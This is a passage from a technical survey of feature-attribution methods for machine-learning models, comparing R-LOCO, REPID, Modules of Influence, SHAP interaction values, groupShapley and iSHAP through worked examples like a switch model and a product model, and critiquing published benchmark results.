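| Method | Switch model | Curved terms | Products |
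|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the raw features | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Increases averaged over all samples | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

R-LOCO's lead over SHAP is probably smaller than it looks. On the switch model, SHAP barely beat random guessing (40%), although exact SHAP values would do far better, as calculated earlier. The comparison also favours methods that average over a region. A feature the model uses can have a small SHAP value at one point because the feature's value there is close to average, and averaging over a region removes this effect. A fairer test would have clustered the absolute SHAP values and averaged them in the same way.

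The scores measure only whether the top features are right, so they don't show whether each sample is in the right group. As a further check, Amoukou and Brunel trained a decision tree to predict the R-LOCO clusters, and its first split was at $s = 0$. But the tree as printed gives most samples on both sides of that split the same cluster label, so it is weak evidence that the clusters match the two rules.

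R-LOCO fails on the product model. When either feature is removed, the best prediction is zero, so both increases in error are 1 for every sample. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge this problem for $x_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$, where both increases are $x_2^2$. They suggest adding the signed change in prediction to each row, and say that this separates the two groups. It doesn't if $x_2$ can be positive or negative, because the samples $(-1, -0.5)$ and $(1, 0.5)$ belong to opposite groups but have identical rows, $(0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5)$.

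Amoukou and Brunel proved that R-LOCO's explanations don't depend on other regions' coefficients if every cluster lies inside one true region. If a cluster includes members from other regions, the error grows with their share. The proof applies to features that don't set a region's boundary. The simulations use independent features, but correlation can hide important ones. If one feature is an exact copy of another, removing either doesn't reduce accuracy, so both score zero.

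### Splitting where effects differ

A decision tree can search directly for regions in which a feature has a consistent effect. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) does this for one feature at a time. For each sample, it traces a curve of the model's output as that feature varies and the others stay fixed. If the feature has no interactions, all the curves have the same shape. If the shapes differ, the tree splits the samples on another feature so that the curves within each part are more alike.

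In their example, the slope of $x_2$ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on whether $x_1$ is positive and whether $x_3$ is zero. Splitting on $x_3$ removes 80% of the variance in the slope and splitting on $x_1$ removes 20%, so a tree working on the exact function would split on $x_3$ first. Splitting each part on $x_1$ then removes the remaining variance.

Meng and colleagues note that GADGET, the method from *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, looks for splits that work for several features at once. In the switch model, the curve of $x_1$ has slope 1 when $s$ is negative and 0 when $s$ is positive. The variance of this slope is ¼, as it is for $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, so these four features together contribute 1 to the total disagreement between curves. The curve of $s$ is a step of height $x_3 + x_4 - x_1 - x_2$, which contributes another 1, bringing the total to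 2.

| Split | Disagreement left |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| $x_1$ at 0 | 1.68 |
| $s$ at 0 | 0 |

Splitting on $s$ removes all of it, and the analyst can then read the correct rule on each side. Splitting also works for the product model, where the slope of $x_1$ is 1 or −1, and splitting on $x_2$ makes it constant within each region. This split puts the samples $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which SHAP clustering could never separate, in different regions.

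The tree can still divide the data into regions when no distinct groups exist. In the earlier model $10x_1 + 10x_2 + x_1x_2$, with features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope of $x_1$ changes gradually with $x_2$, yet splitting at $x_2 = 0$ removes 75% of the slope's variance. A tree can also miss a real pattern if each split is chosen without considering later ones. In the model $x_1ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1 with equal chance, splitting on $a$ or $b$ alone leaves the slope of $x_1$ just as variable as before, so neither split helps by REPID's criterion. The curves, like the marginal version of SHAP, can also include unrealistic combinations of correlated features.

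### Fidelity, coverage and running time

In tests on 12 datasets, Seppäläinen and colleagues found that a subset of five local models often reproduced the complex model's predictions on new data about as well as the full set of 500. But low average error and high coverage don't always go together. On the census income data, a single linear model had a lower average error on new samples than the full set of local models, even though it was accurate enough for only about 60% of people. The full set may have done worse partly because each new sample gets the local model of its nearest neighbour in the training data, which may follow a different rule.

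Craig and colleagues compared accuracy on real outcomes across 17 datasets. Their local models achieved a median of 94% of the teacher model's improvement over an ordinary linear model. This supports using the local models for prediction, but the coefficients describe those models rather than the teacher.

Reported running times are hard to compare. In a test on 5,871 airline queries with 128 features, the multilevel tree took about 2 hours and SP-LIME took about 48. Seppäläinen and colleagues, however, report that SP-LIME picks its samples in seconds. SP-LIME probably took 48 hours in the earlier test because it was run for every possible number of samples.

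R-LOCO took 34 seconds on a dataset of California house prices, about the same as LIME and longer than SHAP's 21 seconds. Nearly all of that time went to training, and explaining the test samples took 0.03 seconds. R-LOCO used up to 2.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 7 megabytes for SHAP. CohEx can be much slower, because it recomputes every attribution in each round and repeats the whole search from several starting points. Computing the curves for REPID and GADGET takes 400,000 model predictions with 1,000 samples, 20 features and 20 points per curve.

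Splitting on feature effects is the most promising of these methods for finding unknown subgroups, since it separates the rules in both the switch model and the product model. Those are exact calculations, though, and a trained model's curves would be noisier. An analyst can check the regions by fitting a linear model in each one and measuring its error on new samples. If a single linear model for the whole dataset does nearly as well, the regions add little.

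## Grouping features and measuring interactions

Comparing the columns of the attribution matrix groups features instead of samples. Two columns can be similar because the features interact, because they are correlated, or because both matter for the same samples. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to use the model to compute quantities that the attributions don't contain.

### Modules of Influence

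Moradi's Modules of Influence method groups features by building a graph that links similar ones. It removes the weaker links, then finds densely linked sets of features, called modules. A sample's score for each module is the sum of its attributions for the features in that module.

The default similarity is the cosine of the absolute attributions. If $\phi_{ri}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in row $r$, then

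$$w_{ij} = \frac{\sum_r |\phi_{ri}|\,|\phi_{rj}|}{\sqrt{\sum_r \phi_{ri}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r \phi_{rj}^2}}.$$

This measure is 1 if the absolute values in the two columns are proportional, and lower if the features matter for different samples. Moradi also allows other measures, including ordinary correlation of either the signed or the absolute values.

By default, a link stays in the graph only if each feature is among the other's $k$ most similar features, with $k$ between 10 and 30. The Leiden algorithm then looks for modules with high modularity:

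$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same module}}\Bigl(w_{ij} - \frac{t_i\,t_j}{2m}\Bigr).$$

Here $t_i$ is the total weight of feature $i$'s links and $m$ is the total weight of all links. The subtracted term is the expected link weight between two features with those totals if links were random. A resolution setting multiplies this term, and raising the setting produces smaller modules.

### The switch model as a graph

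In the switch model, the absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ is $\tfrac34|x_1|$ in half the samples and $\tfrac14|x_1|$ in the other half. The factor for $x_2$ is always the same as for $x_1$, and the factor for $x_3$ and $x_4$ is always the other one. The covariance of the absolute attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is therefore

$$0.798^2\left[\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{9}{16}+\tfrac1{16}\right)-\tfrac14\right] = 0.040.$$

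Each column of absolute values has a variance of 0.153, so the correlation is 0.26. The same calculation gives −0.26 for $x_1$ and $x_3$.

| Pair of features | Correlation with signs | Correlation of absolute values | Cosine of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$, or $x_3$ and $x_4$ | 0 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| one from each of these pairs | 0 | −0.26 | 0.38 |
| $s$ and any other feature | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

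A graph of the positive correlations between absolute values would separate $\{x_1, x_2\}$ from $\{x_3, x_4\}$. But $s$ is equally similar to all four features, and each feature can belong to only one module, so the algorithm would have to assign $s$ to one of the pairs arbitrarily.

The default cosine makes the pairs harder to find. Absolute values are never negative, so those of two unrelated normal variables still have a cosine of 0.64. With only five features, the default $k$ keeps every link, and at the standard resolution of 1, putting all five features in one module gives the highest modularity. At a resolution of 1.5, the best modules are $\{x_1, x_2\}$, $\{x_3, x_4\}$ and $s$ alone.

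LIME would give a much clearer graph if its coefficients were exact slopes. The slopes of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when $s$ is negative and 0 when it is positive, and those of $x_3$ and $x_4$ are the reverse, so the correlations are 1 within each pair and −1 between the pairs. Default LIME with nearly flat weights would show no modules, because each feature's score depends only on its own bin.

Even a perfect grouping would not identify the interactions in this model. Features $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a module because the model uses them for the same samples, but each interacts with $s$ rather than with the other.

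### Similar columns without an interaction

Suppose that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and both have mean zero. In the model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, both SHAP values are $x_1/2$. In the product model, both are $x_1x_2/2$. The two columns of SHAP values are therefore identical within each model, and every similarity measure gives the pair the highest possible score in both models, although only the product model has an interaction.

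The features don't have to be exact copies of each other. In a linear model, each feature's SHAP values are its own values rescaled, so the correlation between two SHAP columns equals the correlation between the raw features, apart from its sign. A graph of signed attributions then contains no information about how the model combines features. Moradi does write in the abstract that the method "uncovers correlated feature groups".

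Moradi's measure of interaction between two modules $A$ and $B$ uses the model directly:

$$\mathrm{Syn}(A,B) = \Delta(A \cup B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B).$$

$\Delta(A)$ is the drop in performance when random draws replace the values of the features in $A$, preferably draws that are realistic given the other features. Moradi treats a positive score as evidence of a nonlinear interaction.

If performance is measured by accuracy, however, the synergy can have the wrong sign. Suppose the product model outputs the predicted class and is always correct. Replacing $x_1$ with a random value reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, and so does replacing $x_2$ or both. The synergy is $50 - 50 - 50 = -50$ percentage points, even though the model consists entirely of an interaction.

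Now suppose the model is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ and both are +1 or −1. A realistic replacement for one feature, given the other, is its original value, so replacing either feature alone doesn't change accuracy. Replacing both reduces accuracy to 50%, which gives a synergy of +50 points even though the features don't interact. Moradi reports positive synergy between an education module and an income module, but this could be because education and income carry some of the same information.

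Moradi also found that module scores predict almost as well as the full set of attributions. The area under the ROC curve was 0.912 with 128 attributions and 0.909 with 18 module scores. But a sample's module scores, like its SHAP values, add up to the prediction minus a constant. Any grouping of the features, even a random one, would preserve that total, so the result doesn't show that the modules are meaningful.

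### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg and colleagues extended SHAP from single features to pairs. For features $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other features, let

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

This is the change in the effect of feature $i$ when feature $j$ becomes known. The SHAP interaction value averages it over the sets $S$:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S), \qquad \Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \Phi_{ij}.$$

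The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. The main effect of feature $i$, $\Phi_{ii}$, is its SHAP value minus the sum of $\Phi_{ij}$ over all other features $j$. Each sample has a $d \times d$ table of these values instead of a row of $d$ SHAP values.

In the product model, the only possible $S$ is the empty set, and its weight is ½. The output averages zero unless both features are known, so $\nabla_{12} = x_1x_2$ and the interaction value is $x_1x_2/2$. This uses up the whole SHAP value, and both main effects are zero. The interaction values distinguish the product model from an additive model that has the same SHAP values at $(1, 1)$:

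| Model at (1, 1) | SHAP values | Main effects | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | ½ |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |

Interaction values still don't separate the two subgroups of the product model. At $(-1, -1)$ the interaction value is also ½ and the main effects are also zero, so clustering samples by interaction values would fail in the same way as clustering them by SHAP values.

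In the additive model, copied features correctly get an interaction value of zero only with the marginal version of SHAP. In the conditional version, knowing either copy reveals the other, so $v$ is $x_1$ for either feature alone and for both together. The difference $\nabla_{12}$ is then $-x_1$. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) show more generally that, for two correlated normal features, a linear model has no interaction under the marginal version but generally has one under the conditional version. Analysts should check which version their software uses, because Lundberg and colleagues defined interaction values with conditional averages.

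For tree models, computing all the interaction values takes longer than computing SHAP values by a factor proportional to the number of features. This is because the algorithm explains each sample twice per feature, once with that feature known and once with it unknown.

### What averaging interaction values keeps

The mean absolute interaction value measures how strongly two features interact over the dataset. It is ½ for the product model and zero for the additive model with copied features, so it distinguishes the two models, whereas column similarity does not.

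In the switch model, it is about 0.20 for $s$ paired with each of the other four features and zero for every other pair. A graph of these averages is a star with $s$ at the centre. It correctly shows every interaction, but not that $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong together. Grouping by modularity would put all five features in one module. The graph of absolute attributions shows the two pairs but not the role of $s$.

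The interaction values of individual samples do contain the missing information. The interaction value of $s$ and $x_1$, plotted against $x_1$, falls on a line with slope ¼ when $s$ is negative and −¼ when $s$ is positive. For $x_3$, the two slopes are swapped. Taking absolute values before averaging discards this difference.

Averaging signed interaction values can hide a strong interaction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* gives an example from a model of medical insurance charges. It measures interaction by comparing the effect of smoking when a person's other features keep their actual values with its effect when those features' values come from random people. The average was +\$7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30 and −\$8,804 for other smokers. Averaging over all smokers would partly cancel these values, even though body-mass index and smoking interacted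 far more strongly than any other pair of features in the model.

A negative interaction value can mean that two features substitute for each other or that one has switched the other off. Both cases can produce the same value. For example, if each feature is high half the time, the pair's total interaction value, $\Phi_{12} + \Phi_{21}$, is −0.25 when the output requires at least one feature to be high and both are. It is also −0.25 when the output requires both features to be high and only one is.

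In a test on trained models, rules that used only the sign and size of a feature's own effect and the pair's interaction value never distinguished cases in which two features substituted for each other from cases in which one switched the other off. When the rules also used the summed attribution of all the other features, they identified 89% of the substitution cases and 73% of the switching-off cases.

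### Telling interaction from redundancy

Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, combine the two kinds of column. Let $p_i$ be the column of SHAP values for feature $i$ and $p_{ij}$ the column of its interaction values with feature $j$. They define the synergy of $i$ relative to $j$ as

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\langle p_i, p_{ij}\rangle^2}{\lVert p_i\rVert^2\,\lVert p_{ij}\rVert^2},$$

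which is the share of $p_i$ that lies in the direction of $p_{ij}$. They remove this share from each feature's column and measure how much the remainders overlap, which they call redundancy. Whatever is left counts as independent.

In the product model, $p_1$ and $p_{12}$ are identical, so synergy is 1 and redundancy is 0. In the additive model with copied features, the interaction column is zero and the SHAP columns are identical, so synergy is 0 and redundancy is 1. In the switch model, the method measures $x_1$ and $x_2$ as independent because it keeps the signs.

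Ittner and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated samples and a formula in which $x_1$ interacted with both $x_2$ and $x_3$, an exact copy of $x_2$. $x_2$ and $x_3$ had a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0, and $x_1$ had a synergy of 1 with each of them. They used a single example with perfect copies and explained the formula itself, so the results don't show how the method performs on trained models or partly correlated features.

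In *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, Shamail and McWhite (2025) measure interactions without using attributions. They add features to a model in random order and record how much each one reduces the prediction error. If two features work only together, the error falls when the second is added, and if they are redundant, it falls when the first is added. Their score ranges from −1 for pure interaction to +1 for pure redundancy.

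They compared this score with SHAP interaction values on two simulated problems. SHAP interaction values detected the interaction in $Y = X_1^3X_2$ but not the redundancy between $X_1$ and a noisy copy of $X_1^3$. This is correct for a measure of interaction, but an analyst who also wants to find redundant features needs a second measure. In this simulation, the ordinary correlation between the raw features was enough to detect the redundancy.

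### The test with planted modules

Moradi tested whether Modules of Influence recovers feature modules planted in simulated data. The table gives the adjusted Rand index between the recovered and planted modules, with 95% confidence intervals over three random seeds.

| Basis for grouping | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Cosine of absolute attributions (Modules of Influence) | 0.78 ± 0.06 |
| Mean absolute SHAP interaction values | 0.69 ± 0.08 |
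| Correlations of raw features | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Principal or independent components | 0.44 ± 0.09 |

The intervals of the top two methods overlap, so the top method's lead over the interaction graph is uncertain. Its lead over raw correlations is clearer but hard to interpret, because the simulated data came from several designs and Moradi does not report scores for each design.

In one design, the features within a module are correlated and the output is a sum of one function per module. If those functions are linear, the signed correlations between SHAP columns match those of the raw data. If the correlation within modules is also zero, which the design allows, the modules cannot be identified from either the data or the model. A score averaged over such cases is little evidence of whether the method finds features that act together.

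Another design combines features with logical rules. Its smallest version has two modules of two features each, and the output is 1 if exactly one module has both features above zero. If the features are independent, the mean absolute SHAP interaction value is 0.073 for features in the same module and 0.063 for features in different modules. These values are close because the rule makes all four features interact. The correlations between absolute SHAP values separate the modules much better, at 0.29 within modules and −0.56 between them. Modules of Influence should therefore perform better than the interaction graph on this design, but that would not show that it measures interactions better.

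Moradi lists another baseline, which clusters the attribution columns directly with k-means or spectral clustering, but the results table omits it. Moradi reports that Modules of Influence produced better-separated modules than this baseline but gives no figures, so it is unclear whether building a graph is better than clustering the columns directly.

The test also provides no evidence about LIME. The protocol uses SHAP for all the models and integrated gradients for neural networks, and LIME appears only in a checklist of settings to report.

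### Interactions among three or more features

Pairwise interaction values can mislead when a model contains interactions among more than two features. Consider $f = x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The average output is zero unless all three features are known, so there are no main effects or pairwise interactions. Yet SHAP interaction values spread the three-way interaction over the pairs and subtract some of it from the main effects.

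Several indices extend SHAP to sets of up to $k$ features. With $k = 1$ they all give ordinary SHAP values, and with $k = d$ they give every functional ANOVA term separately. For values of $k$ in between, they differ in how they distribute interactions among more than $k$ features over the smaller sets. The Shapley–Taylor index assigns them all to sets of exactly $k$ features. Faith-Shap uses the scores that best approximate the average outputs $v(S)$, with weights like those in SHAP. The n-Shapley values extend Lundberg and colleagues' approach to larger sets.

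For the three-way product at a sample with output 1, the scores are:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | ⅓ | | |
| Shapley–Taylor, $k = 2$ | 0 | ⅓ | |
| Faith-Shap or n-Shapley, $k = 2$ | −⅙ | ½ | |
| Any of the three indices, $k = 3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each pair here gets one score for the whole interaction, which is twice the SHAP interaction value. Each row adds up to 1, but only the bottom row describes the model correctly. An analyst who stops at pairs would see three pairwise interactions that don't exist and, with two of the indices, a negative main effect for every feature.

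Raising $k$ soon produces more numbers than anyone can read:

| Features | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about $10^{30}$ |

These scores each describe a single prediction. They are also harder to compute, because the difference for a set of $k$ features combines $2^k$ average outputs (*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, 2025).

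*shapiq* (2024) introduced a Python package that makes the calculations easier. It can compute 18 interaction indices and related quantities exactly for small problems, and it includes approximations for larger ones. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends Faith-Shap to any chosen list of interactions, so an analyst can include a few suspected three-way interactions without including them all. The main purpose of PolySHAP is to estimate ordinary SHAP values more accurately.

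### How well interaction indices recover known pairs

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* tested interaction indices on formulas with eight features and known interactions. The models were random forests, XGBoost and neural networks, trained on 3,000 noisy samples. For each explained sample, the paper ranked all feature pairs by interaction size and counted how many of the top $k$ truly interacted, where $k$ was the true number of interacting pairs.

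The pairwise version of n-Shapley values got 94% to 95% of the top places right, and SHAP interaction values for tree models got 91%. When the researcher averaged the scores over samples before ranking, both methods put the true pairs first for every formula and every model they could handle. Averaging attributions hides interactions, but once a method has separated the interactions out, averaging their sizes makes them easier to identify.

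One formula included an interaction between $x_3$ and $x_4$, and $x_1$ and $x_3$ had a correlation of 0.8. The averaged scores ranked the interacting pair first, even though column similarity could easily have linked the correlated pair.

By contrast, Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure for whole datasets, got only 54% of the top places right for XGBoost and 15% for neural networks, though it had made no mistakes on the random forests.

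The test is easier than real work because the scoring used the true number of pairs, which an analyst wouldn't know. Trained models also contain small interactions that aren't in the data. Even for an additive formula, which has no interactions, the largest interaction in the tree models was about 4% to 5% of the output's standard deviation. An analyst therefore needs a threshold for ignoring small interactions, and could base it on the largest interactions in models trained on outcomes simulated from an additive model.

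Recovery was also less reliable with more features. When a dataset had five interacting pairs among 10 to 100 features, SHAP interaction values ranked 80% to 84% of those pairs in the top five for a single sample. With 200 features, the figure was 74%, and each explanation took about 17 seconds.

### Groups chosen in advance

If the analyst already knows which features belong together, there is no need to discover modules. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group as one player in the Shapley formula. For a division of the features into $G$ groups, the score of group $g$ is

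$$\phi_g = \sum_{T \not\ni g} \frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{g\}) - v(T)\bigr],$$

where $T$ is a set of other groups and $v(T)$ is the average output when all the features in those groups are known. With 50 features in five groups, this takes about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ times fewer terms than calculating a SHAP value for each feature.

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning or by statistical dependence. In a car insurance example, they divided 23 features into three groups covering personal information, the driver's track record and the car. For a driver with ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence, the track record greatly increased the predicted chance of a claim.

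A simpler approach is to add up the ordinary SHAP values in each group, as Moradi does to get module scores. Jullum and colleagues proved that the two approaches give the same values if the groups are independent and don't interact with each other. Otherwise they can differ. If the features of the three-way product form the groups $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$, the summed SHAP values at an output of 1 are ⅔ and ⅓, but groupShapley gives each group ½. SHAP divides the interaction among features, so the larger group gets a larger sum, whereas groupShapley divides it among groups.

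When features are independent, pairwise interactions cannot make the two approaches give different results. If the two interacting features are in different groups, both approaches give each group half of the interaction. Jullum and colleagues nevertheless report large differences in a simulation with independent features and nonlinear pairwise interactions. These differences must have another source, most likely the random sampling they used to estimate the average outputs.

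The choice of approach can matter in practice. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) uses a credit model whose features are income, the number of payments under three months late and the number over three months late. The applicant has 40 late payments, all over three months late, and either these or the income is enough to bring the output close to 1. The late payments and the income then get an attribution of about ½ each.

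A bank could record the same history as two features, the total number of late payments and the number over three months late. The model can make identical predictions from these features, but both are now 40, and either is enough on its own. Each of the three features gets about ⅓, so the summed score for late payments rises to ⅔. The groupShapley score stays at ½ because it doesn't depend on how the information is recorded within a group.

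Neither approach tests whether the chosen groups are right. A group can have a high score because its features interact, have separate effects, or include one feature that accounts for the whole score. The Owen value, which Chen and colleagues also describe, divides a group's score among its members, but it doesn't separate interactions from main effects either.

### Discovering interacting groups

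Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, search for the groups instead. Their method, iSHAP, divides the features into groups whose separate effects add up to the prediction as closely as possible. With the average output set to zero, it minimizes

$$\Bigl(f(x) - \sum_{g} v(g)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{g} \frac{|g|\,(|g|-1)}{2}.$$

The first term is large if strongly interacting features are in different groups. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every pair of features that share a group, because without it, one group with all the features would always fit perfectly. To shorten the search, iSHAP first tests each pair for an interaction and considers only groups whose members are connected through interacting pairs.

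At $(1, 1)$ in the product model, each feature alone has a value of 0, so keeping them separate gives a squared error of 1. Grouping them removes this error but adds a penalty of $\lambda$. In the additive model with copied features, each feature has a marginal value of ½ at that point. These values already add up to the prediction, so iSHAP keeps the features separate. Unlike column similarity, iSHAP therefore groups only the features that interact.

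Xu and colleagues tested iSHAP on random formulas with planted groups of independent features. It recovered the groups more accurately than n-Shapley values did. The faster version of its search could handle 100 features, while the n-Shapley calculation didn't finish within ten minutes for more than ten. Removing the pairwise test made the recovered groups less accurate. As in Ittner and colleagues' example, the method explained the formulas themselves rather than trained models.

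The groups from iSHAP apply to one prediction at a time. For a sample from the switch model with positive $s$ and $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 0$, $x_3 = 0.5$ and $x_4 = 0.1$, the best division at Xu and colleagues' setting of $\lambda = 0.005$ groups $s$ with $x_1$ and $x_3$, if the test detects the interactions with $s$. The group includes $x_1$ because $s$ switches off its expected effect, and it leaves out $x_4$ because its value is too small to justify the penalty for including it. Another sample under the same rule could produce a different group. To get groups for the whole dataset, an analyst could run iSHAP on many samples and count how often it groups each pair of features together, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.
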